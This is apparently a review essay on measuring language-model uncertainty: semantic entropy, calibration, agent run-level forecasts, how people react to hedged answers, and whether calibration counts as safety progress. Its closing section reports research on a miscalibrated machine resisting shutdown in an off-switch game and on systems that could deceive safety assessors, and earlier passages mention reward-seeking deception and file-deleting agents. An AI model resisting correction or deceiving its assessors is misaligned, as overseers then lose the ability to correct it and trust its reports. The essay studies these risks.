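Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of outcomes. It is the sum of −p ln p over all of them, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. *Semantic entropy* applies this measure to the meanings of answers. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A second language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together.
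3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked for the capital of France: "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. The entropy over wordings is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

and the entropy over meanings is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

The difference came only from phrasing, and what remains is the disagreement between Paris and Lyon. (This version counts samples. When token probabilities are available, the method can use those instead.)

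In the first tests, Kuhn's group sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open base model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83. The sampled answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the signal came from answers varying more when the model was guessing.

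Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues later ran a larger comparison in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They used six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics.

| Method | Graded answers needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
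| P(True) | A few, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | None | 0.691 |
| Trained probe of the internal state | Hundreds | 0.687 |

These models are old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, while semantic entropy performed about the same.

Semantic entropy's most useful property for safety is that it needs no graded training questions, since nobody has graded answers from a setting they did not foresee. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. But semantic entropy only ranks answers. An entropy of 0.61 is not a probability of being right, so setting a threshold for a given error rate still requires graded answers. For a related reason, Kuhn's group avoided the Brier score, which would require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct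 answer.

### Errors that repeat

If the model had answered "Lyon" all ten times, there would be one group and the entropy would be zero, the same as for ten correct answers. The method detects what Farquhar's group call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers say the method does not help with misconceptions learned from training data, systematic errors in reasoning, or a model that misleads its user in pursuit of a reward.

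*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes an answer with low semantic entropy as "more trustworthy" and the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The first claim is true on average. But a gate that relied on this score alone would still let through every error that a model makes consistently, including the confident misdiagnoses that worried Amodei's group.

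This matters more when more of a model's errors are consistent. The AUROC of 0.79 covers all kinds of wrong answers, so a large share of the errors in 2023 models must have been arbitrary. That share could be smaller in models with more factual knowledge, but the 2024 results cannot show whether it is.

Grouping can also cause false alarms. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

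### Calibration over meanings

In the Paris example, the most common meaning has 70% of the samples. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, treat this share as the model's confidence, which gives a free-form answer the kind of confidence that a classifier has. A model is calibrated over meanings if, among questions where the top meaning has a 70% share, that meaning is right 70% of the time.

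Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting tokens, so it is not obvious that this confidence should be accurate. The researchers offer an explanation. Suppose that on many questions a base model gives its top meaning 70% of the probability, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down every wording of the top meaning until they total 60%, and scale up everything else from 30% to 40%. Its average training loss on those questions would change by

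$$-\left[0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right] \approx -0.023$$

which is an improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproved.

How easy the adjustment is depends on the question, because the model writes one token at a time. To make every answer that means "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, so it must estimate its answer before writing it. That is simple for a capital city, but when a model works through a mathematics problem step by step, the final answer usually depends on reasoning it has not yet written. The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect good calibration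 after step-by-step reasoning, or after preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which do not train a model to predict text.

The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, taking 50 samples per question from models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied with a word or a full sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones.

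Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though well under 100% of the samples gave it. Fine-tuned chat models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, which meant their samples agreed with each other more often than they were right.

In one comparison of Mistral 7B at different stages of training, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. Zhu's group had found that most of the loss of calibration came from instruction tuning, whereas this result points to preference training. It does not overturn the earlier finding, because it covers one family of models and measures calibration over meanings instead of tokens.

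Researchers can measure a single, well-defined confidence for short answers. Doing so takes dozens of samples per question, and the measure is most accurate in base models, which few people use directly.

### Answers with many claims

A biography written by a model contains many claims, and no single probability describes them all. Sampling the biography again does not help much, because one version may discuss the person's family where another discusses their career. Comparing the two would measure uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about whether the claims are true.

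Farquhar's group therefore scored each claim separately. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers extracted 150 claims and checked them by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times without seeing the biography. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged it over the claim's questions to get the score.

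This separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). But after each method discarded the 20% of claims it scored as most doubtful, the claims left by P(True) were slightly more accurate. The test had only 150 claims, so small differences like this mean little.

Scores for claims do not combine easily into a score for the whole text. If each of 30 claims has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is only 21%. But errors in a text are rarely independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, cite evidence that a model may defend an early false claim in later sentences even though it can identify the same claim as wrong when shown it alone. (This is Moule Lin's group, not Stephanie Lin's, which trained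 GPT-3 to state its confidence.)

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that open-ended text still has no agreed definition of confidence or correctness. They regard grouping answers by meaning as a starting point, and argue that developers should meanwhile report calibration on tasks with clear answers.

### An uncertain question or missing knowledge

Disagreement among samples is also a poor warning of error when a question has several good answers. Suppose a model is asked for a prime number below 20 and gives each of the eight possible answers equally often. Its semantic entropy is ln 8, or 2.08, more than three times that of the model that split its answers between Paris and Lyon, even though every answer is correct.

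Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question or the task *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic*. In theory, one can separate them by comparing many models that are all consistent with the training data:

$$\text{entropy of the averaged prediction} = \text{average entropy of each model} + \text{disagreement between models}$$

If one model always answers Paris and another always answers Lyon, their averaged prediction is split evenly, and all of its entropy (0.69) comes from disagreement between the models, which indicates missing knowledge. If each model is itself split evenly between both answers, the total entropy is the same but the models don't disagree, which suggests that the question allows both.

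A deployed language model is only one model, as Lin and colleagues note, so the last term is zero and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the question. Researchers have tried substitutes for separate models, such as training several small sets of added parameters and comparing the results. Semantic entropy does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions call for different responses, and a single confidence score cannot show which response is needed. Both papers recommend looking up more information when knowledge is missing. For ambiguous questions, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining, while Lin's group recommend asking the user what they meant. Asking seems better when a user can reply, since the model may know the answer to every reading of the question.

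### Calibration over a whole run

An *agent* is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results. Lin's group add three kinds of uncertainty that arise from acting to the two above: tools and environments may return wrong or outdated results, early errors may carry into later steps, and one agent may accept a false claim from another.

Semantic entropy is difficult to apply to sequences of actions. Two differently written database queries can return the same result, and the same request can return different results if something has changed in between. A model that classifies whether sentences imply each other therefore cannot identify which actions are equivalent. Sampling a whole run ten times also takes a lot of compute, and repeating a run that sends an email means sending another email each time.

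Lin's group distinguish two kinds of calibration. An agent is calibrated at the level of steps if the steps to which it gives 90% confidence succeed 90% of the time. It is calibrated over a whole run if, for every step t,

$$P(\text{the task finally succeeds} \mid \text{estimate after step } t = r) = r$$

among the runs that get that far. The first does not guarantee the second. Imagine a two-step task in which both steps succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time and the task never does.

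Errors cluster in real runs too. The researchers tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per run. They counted a step as an error if it moved the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs would get through them without an error, but 62% did.

The researchers also had agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Their summary score, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, is the usual ECE computed by comparing each estimate with the final outcome. They warn that it can hide errors, because underconfidence early in a run may cancel overconfidence later. The table therefore shows the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. HotpotQA is the set of multi-paragraph questions that Damani's group used,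 but here the agents had a search tool and could take at most six steps.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in a run, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 estimates. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so a run still going near the limit has usually gone wrong. The agents did not lower their estimates enough to reflect this. On ALFWorld, a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.76. Qwen's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.53, and Llama's had 0.29, which is worse than chance. On HotpotQA, where runs are short,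 Gemini's estimates ranked runs better than the step count did.

For the larger Qwen model, ordinary recalibration, with one correction fitted to all steps together, improved the summary score from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

An agent's confidence in its individual actions and its confidence in the whole task can even be wrong in opposite directions, so checking one can give a misleading idea of the other. Late in the ALFWorld runs, the smaller Qwen model's confidence in its individual actions was about 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high.

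The first error usually came early, about 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, the models' average confidence in the action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because recovering had used up too many of the 50 steps. The evidence on long runs comes only from these two small models, and much more capable agents may recover more often or give better warning of their errors.

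Deciding when a person should step in takes more than an accurate forecast of failure. Two runs can have the same chance of failing when one agent is about to open the wrong file, which is easy to undo, and the other is about to email the wrong person. Lin's group argue that the decision should depend on how much an intervention would improve the expected outcome, which can't be worked out from the probability of failure alone.

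## What people do with a model's stated uncertainty

The classifier argument assumed that an operator would see a warning and respond well. With chatbots, the person who has to respond is usually a member of the public, and several experiments have tested how well people do this.

### How sure people think a model is

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's reliability from its text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's explanation of each answer, without seeing the model's own probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

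Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Part of this overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions, which they spread across the models' whole range of confidence. The models were right only about half the time on the exam questions, and readers had no reason to expect so many errors.

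In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure, in three lengths. Readers' estimates followed the wording, but they also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words did not help readers spot errors, since their AUROC for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

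Readers also seem to treat answers that express no doubt as confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the opening words of answers about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's", and about 90% chose to look up the answer after a *hedge*, a phrase that expresses doubt. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as often as on the emphatic ones. Models also usually write plain statements. When Zhou's group gave exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models without mentioning confidence, at most 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

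### Hedges that reduced mistakes

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges prevent errors. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

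| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

People were about nine percentage points more accurate when the AI's answers included first-person hedges than when the same answers had no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, because the AI was wrong half the time and misled people more than it helped them. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who worked alone.

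The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They must have helped by making people more careful, and how much that is worth depends on how often the system is wrong. In the first-person group, people got 52.0% of questions right when the AI's answer was wrong and hedged, and 43.6% when it was wrong and unhedged. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. For a system that is right a share $a$ of the time, a random hedge therefore changes accuracy, in percentage points, by

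$$8.4\,(1-a) - 3.0\,a$$

which is positive only if $a$ is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges the same calculation gives about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedging would do slight harm in a system that is right 90% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a related point, that a model which hedges every response gives its users no useful signal.

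Hedges that track errors should do much better, and Zhou's group tested an ideal version. Participants played 50 rounds of a game about capital cities with an AI assistant. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored zero. After each round, they got feedback on their decision. The researchers recruited 25 new people for each of three versions:

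| Assistant's wording | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches correctness | 97% (all 50 rounds) | 97% (all 50 rounds) |
| Five wrong answers sound sure in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sound unsure in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

People can use hedges when the hedges are accurate. When a model expressed too much doubt, people did worse at first than when it made confident errors, but they recovered fully. People who had seen confident errors were still making worse decisions after the wording had become reliable, and some had begun to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

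These results are probably optimistic. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless ones. In the best version, the wording also separated right from wrong answers perfectly, so the assistant had perfect discrimination, which no real model has, as well as good calibration.

### Confidence that did not improve decisions

Steyvers and colleagues used existing ratings from their second experiment to estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match, such as those for an explanation that expressed uncertainty about an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

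However, their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%.

Better information could hardly have helped, because even a reader who knew the exact probability of every answer would have followed the model nearly every time. Someone who wants the right answer should overrule the model only when they are more likely than the model to be right. Steyvers and colleagues cite a score of about 35% for people without specialist knowledge on similar questions. With four options, the model's top choice always has a probability of at least 25%. If the model's confidence is accurate, only answers with a probability between 25% and 35% are worth overruling, and the models rarely had such low confidence.

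A model's inaccurate confidence can make people's judgments worse. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people yes-or-no reasoning questions and let them revise their answers after seeing a model's answer, with or without its stated confidence. People working alone on similar questions had been only slightly overconfident, putting their chance of being right at 70% when they were right 66% of the time.

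Seeing a model's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, and also seeing the model's confidence did not raise it significantly further. Participants' overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the confidence. The models in the study were badly overconfident, and even the answers that the researchers classed as low-confidence had a stated confidence between 80% and 90%. Those answers made participants more confident without improving their accuracy.

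In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and explaining the AI's uncertainty did not affect their confidence.

More detailed displays have not helped either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted Kim's design for 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Participants saw GPT-4o mini's answers to eight medical questions, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

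Accuracy was 66% without scores and between 62% and 65% with them, and the differences were not significant. People did behave differently, but not always more cautiously. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often (73% against 67%). Those who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for the group without scores, and opened fewer of the links in the answers. Some users may treat a detailed account of uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

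Random hedges helped in Kim's study, but scores from a real model did not help in Villavicencio's. One plausible reason is that the scores gave little warning. Villavicencio's group deliberately did not select them for quality, and they note that such scores often stay high even when the answer is wrong. A hedge at the start of an answer is also harder to overlook than a coloured bar beside it.

General warnings can be as effective as specific ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam and estimated numbers from images. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting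 and implied answers reduced reliance on wrong advice but took more time. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about relying on the model. The logic questions are the closest these experiments come to law, but they test general reasoning rather than legal work.

### When a reader can act on a warning

Showing uncertainty has helped people working with classifiers. Kim's group cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people were better at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw a system's numerical confidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a 2024 result in which people made better decisions when shown a classifier's uncertainty than when shown its prediction alone.

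The successes with language models seem to differ from the failures in two ways. First, participants in the successes had a good alternative to the model's answer. Kim's participants could search the web, and those who relied on searching got 74% of the questions right, compared with the AI's 50%. In Zhou's game, looking up the answer was free and safe. Steyvers's participants, by contrast, had only their own knowledge, which was worse than the model's. An alternative is not enough by itself, because Villavicencio's participants could also search and that study was still one of the failures.

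The second feature is a signal that people can learn to read. In the version of Zhou's game with accurate wording, players got feedback after every round, and by the last 30 rounds they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Feedback doesn't guarantee better decisions, since Kapoor's participants also got it and their average accuracy hardly depended on which scores they saw. Outside a study, someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never find out whether the answer was right.

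A trained reader is closer to the operator in the classifier argument. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then revise their answers after seeing a model's answer with its sources. The model gave citations instead of a confidence score, but citations also suggest how far to trust an answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

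The model was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating an answer thought a citation supported it, and 66% of the time otherwise, so perceived support was evidence that an answer was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the model's right one in 77% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% when they did not. But when the physician had started with the right answer and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

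Those numbers are small. The physicians also judged for themselves how well the citations supported the answers, so an answer that seemed convincing for other reasons may have made its citations look better. Still, their medical training did not protect them well from errors that came with a reassuring signal.

There is less evidence from everyday use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two public collections, using a language model to classify the replies. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Hedged answers were associated with more replies of both kinds, with a slight tilt towards asking for support. The tilt was clearer in conversations about technical help.

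This suggests that people respond to hedges outside experiments, but it doesn't show that the hedges caused the response, because models may hedge on answers that users would have questioned anyway. The data also leave out users who left to check elsewhere or stopped replying. The answers often gave users little to check, since almost a third referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

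### Why chatbots rarely sound unsure

Models seldom hedge without prompting, which matters if hedges can help. Zhou and colleagues trace this to preference fine-tuning. Their results suggest a loop in which annotators mark down answers that express uncertainty, reward models learn to do the same, and language models trained with those reward models sound more confident. People then rely more on the language models and may come to expect a confident tone.

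There is some evidence for the first step, though it is weak. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train an open reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so annotators did not favour expressions of certainty, but they seem to have disliked expressions of doubt. However, they may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse. When Zhou's group told models to express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones, so an annotator who cared only about accuracy would also reject more hedged answers.

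The second step has better support. Zhou's group gave the reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening phrase of a reply, so the accuracy of the answer could not affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Leng's group found a related bias towards high numerical confidence in every reward model they tested.

For the third step, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the instruction-tuned version used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal, but its chat models had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers did not train a model on preference data with the bias removed, which would have tested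 the cause directly.

The claim that users' reactions influence training is an inference. In Kim's study, first-person hedges made people's answers more accurate, but people who saw them were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A developer guided by user satisfaction would have a reason to remove the hedges, but none of these studies observed a developer doing so.

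Steyvers and colleagues also treat preference fine-tuning as a hypothesis, and they suggest another possible cause that doesn't depend on people disliking doubt. A language model that has already written its answer tends to continue with text that fits that answer, so its explanation may support the answer however uncertain the choice was.

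## Whether better calibration makes a language model safer

The experiments with users tested whether warnings improve people's decisions. They don't settle whether a lower calibration error counts as progress on safety or only reflects a more capable model. This matters to anyone choosing which safety research to fund, because developers will make models more capable anyway.

### Calibration or capability?

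In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, had argued in 2022 that calibration contributes to an organisation's safety.

For calibration, they tested 26 chat models and 27 base models on the MMLU exam questions, and 44 image classifiers on ImageNet. They used the Brier score and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root. The table shows how strongly better performance on each score correlated with accuracy.

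| Correlation with accuracy | Chat models | Base models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Ren's group treats any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests in their study correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ranking models by Brier score is therefore almost the same as ranking them by accuracy, while RMS error gives a very different order. The results were similar on other sets of questions and after temperature scaling.

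The reason lies in how the Brier score splits into two parts. If c is a confidence level and $a_c$ is the share of answers at that level that are right, then

$$\text{Brier score} \;=\; \underbrace{E\bigl[(a_c - c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration term}} \;+\; \underbrace{E\bigl[a_c(1-a_c)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS error. The refinement term equals uncertainty minus resolution in the three-part split from the first section. It is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it shrinks almost automatically as a model becomes very accurate. Three imaginary models show the effect:

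| Model | Answers right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| D | 95% | Always 100% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| E | 60% | 90% on half its answers and 30% on the rest, accurate both times | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Model D is worse calibrated than Model C and gives no warning of any of its mistakes, but a company that replaced Model C with Model D could still announce that its Brier score had fallen by almost four-fifths. Model D makes far fewer mistakes, which is good for the company's users, but the company would have wanted that improvement even if it had no interest in calibration.

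Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS error. They accept that the Brier score can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but doubt researchers would stick to a rule limiting it to that use, because similar rules in other areas have not lasted.

The drawback of switching to RMS error is that it leaves out the refinement term, which reflects discrimination as well as accuracy. Models C and E both have an RMS error of zero, but Model E is much more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. Either of two additions would show the difference: reporting AUROC next to the calibration error, or comparing each model's Brier score with the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. That baseline score is 0.24 for Models C and E and 0.0475 for Model D, and only Model E does better than its baseline.

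The low correlations support treating calibration as distinct from capability. So does the same study's finding that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Fine-tuning makes a model more useful to customers, so it would be unlikely to worsen calibration if calibration were only a measure of capability.

Ren's group measured the probabilities that models available by 2024 assigned to multiple-choice options, so their results are weak evidence about the confidence that today's models state in words. In Michael's more recent study, reasoning models stated much better calibrated confidence than ordinary chat models, so calibration and capability may now be more closely linked. Kadavath's group and Jiang's group had also found that larger models in the same family were better calibrated. If calibration does improve with scale, safety researchers have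 less need to work on it, at least in base models.

A measure can also be distinct from capability without being good for safety. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is any good, since random scores would have a low correlation too.

### What an average leaves out

ECE and RMS error average over all the questions in a test, counting each one equally. Suppose a model answers a million questions with 99.9% confidence and gets 1,000 wrong. Its calibration error is zero, even if all 1,000 errors are among 2,000 questions about drug doses. The model would then be wrong on half of the dose questions while claiming to be almost certain. Measuring calibration separately on those questions would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to check them.

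Very rare failures may not appear in a test. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests, but that behaviour would occur about 1,000 times in a service that handles a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. They estimate the probability that each request in the test produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases, so a developer can extrapolate from them. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

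*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for the related task of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour so that developers can study it before release. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples ordinary responses, keeps those that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes the model on them. The baseline needs a lot of computation for very rare behaviours, because finding one example of something that happens once in a million responses takes about a million samples.

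Both lines of work study the probability that a model will do something, whereas calibration concerns the probability that an answer is right. The two come apart most clearly in agents. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of deleting files it should keep, and it states 99.9% confidence that each step is correct. Its confidence in its steps is perfectly calibrated. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it deletes the files at least once is

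$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that the most advanced models can take actions at very low probabilities, and note that standard calibration metrics would miss this.

A cautious decision also depends on how bad the outcome would be. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured caution directly, using tasks in which agents could inspect safety evidence before acting and the possible harm varied from low to high.

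| Model | Inspected the evidence | Responded correctly when the evidence called for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 93.8% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 88.0% |

Models inspected more often when the possible harm was greater, and most of the increase came between low and medium severity. They differed much more in whether they inspected than in what they did after finding a serious problem. When they explained their decisions, they gave probability more weight than it seemed to have in their behaviour. A calibration score would have measured little of this, because an agent could correctly put the chance of a disaster at 2% and go ahead anyway, or overestimate the chance and stop.

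Developers' own risk judgments can also depend on a few events. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and good average results elsewhere would not have offset those incidents.

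### When errors do not come from ignorance

The 2016 argument was about a system that makes mistakes because its training did not prepare it for the situation. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, extended the argument to systems that might be dangerous in themselves. "Calibrated confidence reports" is one of the 29 research directions they examine for potential to reduce the risk of human extinction.

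They suggest several uses for calibrated uncertainty. It could help a system recognise when it needs shutdown or repair. Low confidence in its own performance could trigger more human oversight, and a system could direct limited human feedback to the cases where it is least sure. For this last use, calibration would only have to make the choice of cases better than random. Poor calibration can also make a system less safe. They cite a 2017 analysis of an "off-switch game", a simple model of a machine deciding whether to let a person turn it off. In this analysis, wrong starting assumptions leave the machine miscalibrated about when to defer, and it resists correction.

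Some of these uses involve confidence about more than a single answer. Critch and Krueger would also like developers to have a calibrated estimate, before deploying a powerful system, of the probability that its decisions fit human interests.

Their own example shows why that is difficult. Bob offers Alice an investment that he says has a 99% chance of doubling her money, but Alice finds that only 65% of the investments he rated above 95% doubled. Charlie makes the same claim but has no track record, so Alice can judge him only by how little research he has done. Estimates of whether a new and powerful system is safe would be more like Charlie's, because there are few past cases to compare them with and nobody wants to collect the failures needed to check them.

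Critch and Krueger also say that calibrated reports about safety might be fundamentally harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors. They suggest that other tools for examining a system's internal workings might detect such a plan. Kadavath and colleagues, who had the same worry, list "non-deceptiveness" separately from calibration and self-knowledge among the parts of honesty, so by their account a model could have one without the others.

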